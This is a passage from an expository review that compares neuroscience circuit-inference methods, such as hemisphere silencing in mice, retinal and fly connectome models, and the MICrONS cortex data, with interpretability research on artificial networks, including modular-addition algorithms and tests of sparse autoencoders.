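|---|---|---|
| Each hemisphere holds it alone | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
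| Both hold it, and each can restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Each needs the other to hold it | Both sides lose the plan | Neither side recovers |
| Both copy it from another brain area | The silenced side recovers | Both sides recover |
| **Result** | **The silenced side recovered** | **Neither side recovered before the delay ended** |

Only the theory in the second row matches both results. Silencing one hemisphere ruled out the first and third theories, and silencing both ruled out the fourth. As a further test, the researchers cut the connections between the hemispheres and silenced one hemisphere. The silenced hemisphere could no longer recover, although the other was undisturbed.

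Existing models predicted that activity after the interruption would resume where it had stopped and stay behind schedule. In the mice, it caught up to where it would have been without the interruption. Shaul Druckmann, a theorist on the team, found that the existing models could reproduce this once they included two connected hemispheres that could each hold the plan.

This answer did not hold for every mouse. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both hemispheres while silencing one. In many mice, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also erased the plan from the right, and neither side recovered it, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had been using their right whiskers, which send signals to the left hemisphere. In mice trained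 to use their left whiskers, the right hemisphere tended to dominate.

The circuit also extends beyond the two hemispheres. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing parts of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, abolished planning activity in the hemispheres for the rest of the delay. So the mouse experiments showed how the hemispheres depend on each other, but they did not identify everything that keeps the plan going or show how the neurons within one hemisphere sustain it.

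### Do the most selective units matter most?

Li and colleagues chose the neurons to silence partly because those neurons' activity predicted the movement. Researchers often choose targets this way, assuming that a strongly tuned unit is important for the property it responds to.

A unit's tuning shows what makes it active, but its importance also depends on what the rest of the network does with its activity. Suppose two units help to tell cats from dogs. The first has an activation of 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, and its outgoing weight is 0.1, so it adds 1 to the "cat" score for a cat and nothing for a dog. The second has activations of 6 and 4 and a weight of 2, so it adds 12 for a cat and 8 for a dog. The second unit is much less selective, but it adds 4 more to the score for a cat than for a dog, compared with 1 more for the first unit. A selective unit can also be redundant if other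 units carry the same signal.

In a 2018 study that Lindsay reviews, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested the assumption and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing selective units from an image-recognition network even improved its classifications. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Alish Dipani and Hu's co-author Apurva Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. Dipani and Ratan Murty's related conference paper, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, used a standard brain-imaging test to find selective units in 35 networks. The units' selectivity differed systematically from that of human visual cortex, so results about selective units in networks may not carry over to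 the brain.

Other networks do depend on their selective units. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle trained networks on natural images without category labels, and units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words emerged. Removing the units for one category selectively impaired recognition, and the deficits differed between categories. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested both removal and stimulation in a model whose selective units form regions, as in the brain. Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired the model's perception of faces, and stimulating face-selective units biased the model towards seeing faces whatever the picture contained.

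Both studies intervened on whole groups of selective units, which may explain part of the disagreement, since a group is harder to replace than a single unit. Selectivity is a reason to test a unit or group by intervention, but it is no substitute for the test. Even the face experiments, described in the study as showing that the units are necessary and sufficient, do not reveal whether the units respond to eyes, to the layout of a face or to something else faces have in common.

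### From choosing an explanation to finding what stays constant

Hu and colleagues organize these lessons into five principles. Before any of them, they ask how much a result depends on the method of measurement. The varying doses in Ahmad and colleagues' study are a good example, because the same component can look inactive or helpful depending on how far the researcher turns down the signal. The five principles then lead from the choice of what to study to a claim about a mechanism:

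1. **Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis.** The right object might be a neuron, a group of neurons or a larger circuit. The results on selective units illustrate the risk of assuming that it is a single unit. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it.
2. **Check whether the system uses the information.** Decoding can't establish this, but interventions can, and the tests that removed selective units belong here.
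3. **Find the part's causal role.** The finches and the language models are both cases in which the effect of an intervention depended partly on how the rest of the system responded. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part might perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have effects, and what it should leave unchanged.
4. **Find how the roles fit together.** The mouse experiments did this by comparing interventions on one hemisphere, on both, and on the connection between them.
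5. **Look for what stays constant.** Researchers should repeat the analysis across individuals, tasks or separately trained networks. In language models, for instance, the algorithm that a circuit follows can stay much the same during training even as the components that carry it out change.

The researchers who lesioned single transistors in the microprocessor did not reach the third step. They identified transistors that a game needed to run but had no hypothesis about what any of them did. The principles don't supply such hypotheses either. Hu and colleagues support the principles with past cases and have not tested whether researchers who follow them find mechanisms more reliably.

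The steps also don't have to come in this order. Researchers may find that what stays constant is at a different level from the one where they began, which leads them back to the first step. In Chen and colleagues' mice, for example, the hemisphere that held the plan most reliably differed between animals, so "the left hemisphere stores the plan" would be a poor general explanation. A rule relating the two hemispheres held up better: the more of the plan the undisturbed hemisphere kept while the other was silent, the more of it both had at the end of the delay.

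## When have recordings led neuroscientists to the right circuit?

Someone has to propose what a circuit's parts might do before an intervention can test it. In the retina, the sheet of tissue at the back of the eye, many of these proposals come from anatomy. Light-sensitive photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres run to the brain. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. Experimenters can control the light that reaches the photoreceptors and record from many ganglion cells at once, but the cells in between are harder to reach. Several teams have therefore inferred the cells in between from the ganglion cells' responses, then checked the inference by recording from some of those in-between cells.

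### Adding one part of the retina at a time

Real, Asari and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Circuit Inference from Function to Structure*, recorded about 200 ganglion cells in the salamander retina while vertical bars flickered at random. They chose 30 cells with stable responses and began with the one-filter model used in receptive-field mapping. They then replaced the single filter with a row of identical "bipolar" units, each looking at a different place:

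firing rate = *g*(*w*₁ *f*(**k** · **x**₁) + *w*₂ *f*(**k** · **x**₂) + …)

Here **x**₁ is the recent stimulus at the first unit's location, **k** is the filter that all the units share, and *f* is each unit's nonlinear output. The ganglion cell adds the units' outputs together with weights *w*, then applies its own nonlinearity, *g*.

A ganglion cell's responses can reveal *f* even if nobody records from a bipolar cell. Suppose a light bar (+1) falls on one unit and a dark bar (−1) on its neighbour. A cell that only adds the two gets 1 − 1 = 0 and does not respond. If *f* first turns negative values into zero, the cell gets 1 + 0 = 1, and it gets 1 again when the bars swap places. A cell that fires at every swap must have a nonlinear step before the addition.

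Real and colleagues added three more parts and tested each model on responses that they had not used for fitting.

| Model | Median share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| One filter and a nonlinearity | 25% |
| Identical bipolar units, added by a ganglion cell | 29% |
| Plus feedback at the ganglion cell's output | 38% |
| Plus feedback at the bipolar units' outputs | 40% |
| Plus a separate delay for each bipolar unit | 42% |

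The most elaborate model has only 108 parameters, compared with 187 for the one-filter model, so adding parameters doesn't explain the improvement. The fitted delays also made anatomical sense, since signals from the edge of a ganglion cell's receptive field arrived a median of 26 milliseconds later than signals from the centre, as expected if the edge signals pass through an extra amacrine cell.

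To check the hidden units, the researchers put fine electrodes into six bipolar cells while recording from ganglion cells. They injected current into each bipolar cell to see which ganglion cells it influenced, and found 14 connected pairs. They then fitted the model to the ganglion cells' responses and compared its bipolar units with the real cells. The median width of the receptive field centre was 243 micrometres in the model's units, 315 in the bipolar cells and 398 in the ganglion cells. The difference between the units and the bipolar cells was not statistically significant, although a real difference of that size could easily go undetected with only 14 pairs.

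The connections matched less well. In the model, a ganglion cell received excitation from bipolar units up to a median of 197 micrometres away, but actual bipolar cells excited ganglion cells up to 368 micrometres away. Real and colleagues point out that the first distance describes what a ganglion cell collects and the second what a bipolar cell sends out. They regard the two profiles as comparable because both have an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. Still, the sizes differ almost twofold, so the experiment supports the model's account of what bipolar cells respond to better than its account of how far their influence spreads.

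Researchers have also found units like bipolar cells using related models. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* (2015) describes a model whose parts represent photoreceptors, bipolar cells and ganglion cells. The method gives a single solution for the units' spatial layout, whereas spike-triggered covariance may return mixtures of a neuron's real filters. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) fitted two-stage models to 40 minutes of responses to white noise. These models predicted ganglion cells' spikes 53% better than one-filter models did, and their hidden units resembled bipolar cells.

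### A network trained on natural scenes

Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, specified much less of the circuit in advance. They recorded from 26 ganglion cells in three salamander retinas during about 50 minutes of natural photographs, jittered to imitate small eye movements. They then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They gave it three layers because signals pass through three strongly nonlinear stages between the photoreceptors and the brain. Each of the two hidden layers had eight types of unit, repeated across the image. The predictions were nearly as accurate as the variability of the cells' responses allowed.

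The researchers checked the network against recordings from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas, made while a random checkerboard flickered. They showed the network the same checkerboard and found the hidden unit whose activity correlated best with each cell's. Unlike a brain score, this comparison matched single units with single cells and used no fitted weights. The best matches were about as close as the best matches between one recorded cell and another. Networks that started from different random weights also developed similar units.

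This is strong evidence that the network contains units that respond like real cells, but its wiring differs from the retina's. In the network, every signal passes through the second hidden layer, while real bipolar cells also connect directly to ganglion cells. A hidden unit can excite some units and inhibit others, which most retinal cells cannot do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect a network whose units could not do both to need more than eight types of unit per layer. They do not claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell.

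What the networks learned depended on the stimuli used to train them. If a light flashes regularly and then skips a flash, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time they would have responded to the missing flash. Networks trained on natural scenes reproduced this burst, even though the training images contained no regular flashes, while networks trained on white noise did not. Training on natural photographs, in which everything moved together, did not produce another kind of response, to an object that moves differently from its background. That response appeared when the researchers trained networks on films of swimming fish.

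The researchers also used the network to suggest how the retina detects a missing flash. They calculated each hidden unit's contribution to the output, which is roughly its activity multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activity. Three types of unit contributed most. Two respond to darkening and one to brightening, and their timing differs. A much smaller model with only these three pathways reproduced the main features of the burst. Experiments on real bipolar cells could test whether the retina uses the same combination.

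### Recovering circuits whose wiring is known

Researchers who work on a real retina do not know the true strength of most connections. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, therefore simulated four small circuits like those in the retina, with 36 or 96 connections each. They showed images to each circuit, recorded only its outputs, and trained a second network to reproduce them. The second network began with many more possible connections than the true circuit, and a penalty on the weights pushed unneeded ones towards zero. To compare the learned weights **a** with the true weights **b**, the researchers used

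score = 2(**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖² + ‖**b**‖²)

which is 1 if the two lists are identical. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the fit finds (2, 0), the score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

All four circuits scored at least 0.9 when the second network had around 500 adjustable weights and enough training images. Three of the circuits had connections that bypassed the middle layer, and recovering these three depended strongly on keeping the number of adjustable weights low. In a real retina, anatomy can help keep this number low, because two cells cannot form a synapse if their branches never reach the same layer.

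Recovery also depended on knowing which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. When the researchers withheld this information, the method failed. A middle cell combined with a direct connection shows one way this can happen. For any input *x*,

ReLU(*x*) = *x* + ReLU(−*x*)

Both sides equal 2 when *x* is 2, and 0 when *x* is −3. The left side describes a circuit in which the input excites a middle cell, and the right side describes one in which the input inhibits the middle cell and also connects directly to the output. No record of inputs and outputs can distinguish these two circuits, but someone who knows that the input excites the middle cell can rule out the second one.

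Bagherian and colleagues proved that an experimenter can recover every weight in a circuit with one hidden layer and direct connections, apart from the order and scale of the hidden units, if all the connections into the hidden layer are known to be excitatory. The proof assumes that no hidden unit is disconnected or redundant. It also requires negative inputs, which neurons that send only positive signals could not supply. The researchers call the sign information necessary, but the theorem shows only that it is sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary comes from the simulations and applies to their fitting method.

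They then studied four types of mouse retinal ganglion cell whose input circuits are not fully known. Their network had 417 adjustable weights and contained four proposed circuits at once. In simulations, fitting the network identified the correct proposal every time. But fitting it to 14 real cells of one type produced a hybrid that none of the four proposals described. Part of the hybrid agreed with earlier experiments, which had found that one kind of bipolar cell excites the ganglion cell and another inhibits it through amacrine cells. The rest was another excitatory pathway, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis for biologists to test.

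In one simulated circuit, reaching a score of 0.9 took about 400 random checkerboards or about 630 natural photographs. This seems to conflict with the salamander results, where the network learned more from natural scenes. The likely explanation is that random patterns are efficient when they engage everything the circuit does, as they probably did in this small simulation. Even a large number of random patterns would help little if they rarely triggered the computation of interest.

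### Predicting activity from a wiring diagram

In the fruit fly, researchers can start from a connectome, which is far more detailed than a sketch of the main cell types. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They set the weight of each connection as

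weight = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

The connectome gave the number of synapses, and molecular data gave the sign. The strength per synapse was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for every connection between the same two cell types. Each cell type's resting voltage and response speed were also unknown. This left 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

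They set these parameters by training the model to estimate motion in videos, without using any recordings. A small decoding network produced the estimates, but it received the neurons' activity only at a single moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. They trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with published recordings from 26 studies. The ten models' median prediction of whether a cell prefers light or dark was correct for all 32 cell types with a known preference. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 detect motion and that their main input cells have no preferred direction.

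These two successes have different causes. A model with the full connectome and random parameters also predicted the light and dark preferences well, so those follow mostly from the wiring and the signs. The same model predicted direction poorly, because that required training on the task. Even with training, predictions were poor when the researchers supplied only the connections between cell types, rather than between individual neurons.

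Even with the full connectome and the task, some of the 50 models got the direction preference of T4c cells wrong. In one group, these cells preferred upward motion, as they do in the fly. In another they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher than the upward group's. In the downward group, two types of input cell, Mi4 and Mi9, had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recordings show that T4c cells prefer upward motion. Discarding the groups that don't match this leaves models that also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

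Theorists have reached a similar conclusion about connectomes in general. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026), a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can settle which one is right. Lappalainen and colleagues found that, in artificial networks, a wiring diagram predicts activity better when there are fewer connections. They built networks that recognized digits, then trained a second set on the same task with the same wiring diagrams but no information about connection strengths. The activity of corresponding units had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When the second set also received noisy estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

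The fly model leaves some disputes about motion detection unsettled. Its T4 cells suppress responses to motion in the wrong direction but do not amplify responses to motion in the preferred direction. That agrees with some voltage recordings, but Haag and colleagues found both effects. The model also gives the wrong response to light for one input cell, Tm4. Researchers have yet to test some predictions from wiring. For example, Seung used the connectome alone to predict that six other cell types help the fly see shapes (*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, 2024).

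### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick called it impossible to obtain "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Their project, MICrONS, recorded from about 75,000 neurons in one mouse as it watched videos, using a protein whose fluorescence changes with neural activity. The team then cut the same piece of tissue into almost 28,000 slices, imaged them with electron microscopes for six months, and reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

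Only part of this material is ready for studying circuits, because people have to correct the automatic reconstructions and match each recorded neuron to its image. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used 148 neurons with corrected axons and 4,811 neurons that received their synapses to test whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. Neighbouring neurons may have similar responses and also more chances to connect, so the researchers compared each neuron's partners with neurons that came within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. The partners' responses were more similar to the neuron's own, both within and between visual areas. Responding to similar kinds of pattern predicted a synapse beyond what proximity explained, but having receptive fields in the same place did not.

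This rule describes which neurons tend to connect, and many circuits could follow it. Ding and colleagues found a similar tendency in artificial networks trained on a simple classification task, and removing connections between similar units harmed those networks more than removing random connections. The rule may therefore be useful for computation, but nobody has yet used the data to explain how this piece of cortex recognizes anything. The recordings cover only excitatory neurons, so anyone modeling the whole circuit would have to infer the inhibitory neurons' activity.

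### Signals outside the wiring and neurons outside the recording

The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* has been known for decades, but the worm's synapses do not fully predict how signals travel. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons with light while recording activity across the worm's head, and measured the effect of one neuron on another for 23,433 pairs. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, and experiments on mutant worms showed that this was partly because neurons also send signals without synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues acknowledge that their fly model omits electrical synapses and chemicals that change how neurons behave, so it could fail where these matter more.

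Modellers can check their models against the worm measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the stimulation of one neuron at a time and produces a map that can be compared with the measured one, a harder test than reproducing ordinary activity.

A model with the wrong connections can imitate ordinary activity especially easily when some neurons are missing from the recording. Suppose a hidden neuron H keeps 90% of its activity at each step, and a recorded neuron R simply copies H's previous value. After a pulse, R's activity is 100, 90, 81 and so on. A researcher who fits a model to R alone will find that

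R at the next step = 0.9 × R now

This equation fits the data perfectly, but it implies that R sustains its own activity, when R keeps none of it. Silencing R for one step would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts that R will stay at zero, while the real neuron returns at once to the value it would have had anyway. More recordings of R would not help. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes a way to estimate how strongly fly neurons affect one another. The method is meant to converge on the right values even when unrecorded neurons influence the recorded ones.

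### Why the retina and the fly were favourable cases

The retina studies also left most neurons unrecorded, but their models included units for the missing cells. The researchers knew from anatomy roughly how many stages to include and, in some models, which cells could connect. A model of R that included a unit for H and ruled out a connection from R to itself could not have led to the same mistake.

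The retina also has few layers between the stimulus and the ganglion cells, so a ganglion cell's responses clearly show the effects of each step, such as the nonlinear step in the bipolar cells. Researchers who study a neuron deep in the cortex have many more unknown steps to infer and much less control over its inputs. The fly model covers more steps, but the researchers who built it had a nearly complete list of connections and a good guess about the circuit's function.

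The salamander studies needed rich stimuli, and a demanding task played a similar role in the fly work. The most convincing results also held up on a different kind of data. For example, models fitted to ganglion cells were tested against recordings from bipolar cells, and models trained on videos were tested against published neural recordings.

These tests mostly concerned what the hidden cells respond to. The researchers either supplied the connections themselves, as in the fly, or tested them only partly, as in the salamander. Anatomists had already outlined the circuits, and the recordings helped fill in details and choose between versions. Doing the same for the microprocessor would have meant fitting a model built from registers and adders, but Jonas and Kording deliberately did not assume those components.

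## What does full access to an artificial network add?

The researchers who modelled the retina and the fly had to infer connection strengths or hidden cells they could not measure. Someone who studies an artificial network can look them up. Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, thought this made the job much easier than a neuroscientist's, and listed six reasons in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

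| What a researcher can do with an artificial network | Difficulty in neuroscience that this removes |
|---|---|
| Record every unit's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same units later | Electrodes reach few neurons, for a limited time, and the signals are noisy |
| Read every connection and its weight | A connectome does not show how strong a connection is, or always whether it excites or inhibits |
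| Study one unit in place of thousands of copies | A brain has too many different neurons to study one by one |
| Build an input from scratch that excites a chosen unit | Natural stimuli mix many properties, so it is hard to tell which one matters |
| Silence, set or rewrite any unit or connection | Lesions, drugs and light are less precise, and nobody can rewrite single synapses at will |
| Share one network with every other laboratory | Every animal's brain is different, and researchers soon lose the neurons they were studying |

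Convolutional networks reuse each filter across the whole image, so many of their units are copies. Olah counts only about 1,000 distinct units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. One team can examine all 1,000, but this advantage is smaller in language models, since even small ones have hundreds of thousands of distinct units.

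To build an image that strongly activates a unit, a researcher starts with random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. They adjust every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, then repeat. For a unit that only adds up weighted pixels, the final image resembles the weights, with bright pixels where the weights are positive and dark ones where they are negative. For a unit deep in the network, the image might show a whole dog's head or just an ear, which helps researchers work out what the unit detects. But researchers usually add constraints to keep the image looking natural, and some of what appears may come from those constraints. Each run also finds only one strong stimulus, so the procedure can miss others that excite the same unit.

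Neuroscientists have tried this too, using an artificial network as a stand-in for the neuron. Olah points out that the resulting picture may contain things that excite the stand-in but not the neuron.

### What access leaves unsolved

Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages when they studied the simulated microprocessor, but the standard analyses still didn't reveal how it worked.

Two years earlier, Gao and Ganguli had asked neuroscientists to imagine being able to measure all the connections, activity and learning in a circuit while an animal behaved. They asked how neuroscientists would get understanding from the data, and whether far less data could have led to the same understanding. Gao and Ganguli's theory suggests that more neurons are often not the main need. The complexity of a task limits how many independent patterns can appear in a recording, however many neurons it includes.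 This limit explained why the activity was so simple in recordings from monkeys that reached in eight directions. Saving every activation in an artificial network should likewise add little if the inputs are all of one kind.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe the main obstacle to such a theory as "not opacity, but complexity". They are optimistic, partly because researchers can measure everything and check predictions easily. But the theory they expect would mostly describe broad statistics of training rather than the mechanism behind a particular answer.

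Full access removes noise, unrecorded units and unknown wiring, but researchers still have to choose which units to describe, because a network may spread one property over many neurons. They also have to choose which inputs to try, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word prompts. If several descriptions fit the network, they have to decide which to accept.

### Reading addition from the weights

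In a small enough network, a researcher can try every input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small network of the same type as today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them.

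The researchers concluded that the network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, much as people add hours on a clock:

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle.
2. It combines the coordinates of *a* and *b* to get the point for their sum:

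   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With only one circle, the correct answer would score barely higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost a full turn. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five circles counted equally, the wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

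Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to the network's weights. They checked the algorithm in several ways. The score formula explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million scores the network gives across all pairs and answers. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

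This passes Feynman's test, since anyone with the formula can predict, without running the network, which wrong answers will score well. It also helped explain why the network memorized its training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, began to get new pairs right. Tracking the five frequencies showed that the network had been building the general method gradually, well before its accuracy on new pairs jumped.

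The Fourier transform happened to suit modular addition. When researchers applied it to networks that multiply modulo a prime number, the weights seemed to use every frequency, and the algorithm looked much harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the transform being unsuited to multiplication.

Putting the numbers in the right order turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition. Successive powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, a list that includes every number from 1 to 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their places in the list, 2 + 3 = 5, and the fifth number is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The researcher had access to every weight in the network from the start, but it took a transform based on this kind of order to show that the network was doing addition. Under that transform, only a few frequencies remained.

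### A clock, a pizza or one family?

Networks that perform the same addition can also differ inside. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the algorithm described above the "clock" and compares two transformers that had learned to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply signals. The other had fixed attention, which can only average the points for the two numbers, and it used a different method, called the "pizza".

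The average of two points on a circle is the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)]

The part in square brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer from the "slice" of the pizza that the midpoint is in. The factor in front depends on the difference between the numbers and sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3 and 11 + 5 both give 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is 87% of the way from the centre to the rim, but 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and carries no information about the sum. The network uses several circles because pairs that are nearly opposite on one are usually closer together on another.

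The pizza score for an answer *c* is the clock score multiplied by the size of that front factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues used this and other differences to tell the networks apart.

| Test | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging the first and second number's points | 33% | 99% |
| Variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation | 0.85 | 0.17 |
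| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

Nudging either point has the same effect in the pizza network because the network uses only their average. In the clock network, the effect of nudging one point depends on the other because the network multiplies them.

A good fit alone would have been weak evidence. After the researchers left only one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%, so someone who had considered only the clock might have accepted it. Similarly, in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), each algorithm's formula explained 81% of the variance in artificial data generated by the other. The paper's analysis therefore also measures how much the scores depend on the difference between the numbers.

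Other researchers doubt that these are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only positive number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, a neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share.

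Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had compared. In every design, the total input to a neuron in the first hidden layer was close to

cos(*wa* + φ₁) + cos(*wb* + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. In both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, the two shifts were usually close to equal. If they are exactly equal, the inputs to all the neurons with one frequency must form a flat disc, the same shape as the pizza's midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one of the original clock networks and one of the original pizza networks, and found this disc in both. They conclude that the clock, as first described, does not arise naturally in training.

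This is good evidence that the networks are more alike than their names suggest, but Zhong and colleagues' measurements still differ between them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the difference between the numbers affects the scores in both designs, but far more in the pizza network. Whether the networks use two algorithms or one depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include, and we can't determine that from the weights.

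### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

Nobody can try every input to a language model, and its single neurons are often hard to label. Researchers hope that the dictionary items of a sparse autoencoder will be better units, but the items can be wrong even if they add up to the right activation. For example, (3, 1) equals both 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), and each sum uses two items. Researchers hope that, over millions of activations, only the true features will allow such short sums.

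Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of items and the correct number to use at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which uses a fixed number of items for every activation, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth found 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none.

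Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect tests. To check these tests, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near random values. They summarize the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, as follows.

| Test | Partly random version | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
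| Can a language model use a description of an item to predict which passages activate it? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Can a single item identify something about a text, such as its topic or language? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can editing items change one fact (the country Paris is in) and not another (the language people speak there)? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. But the most successful baseline was only partly random. Its items had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, so each could have a learned part of up to 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a learned part of 0.6 could matter a great deal. When the researchers fixed the directions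 completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, although the score for identifying texts could still match the ordinary version's. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### A language model with known units

Some of the same researchers then built a language model whose units they knew. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has a block of 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire at each step. The block's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activity. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover this kind of sum.

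The neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. A language model given short descriptions of the neurons correctly predicted which passages would activate them 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary model's neurons and 50% for guessing. Small groups of neurons could also reproduce particular predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the studied model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons active preserved 95% of that probability, while silencing those 11 left about 20% of it. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve 95%, and the median was 12.

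The researchers used one layer of this model to compare a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the block's output from that same output, while the transcoder is trained to predict it from the block's input. Both had 8,192 learned directions and used eight at a time. For each true direction, the researchers found the most similar learned direction, then averaged the similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24, so both methods captured some real information about the true directions, but neither recovered them exactly.

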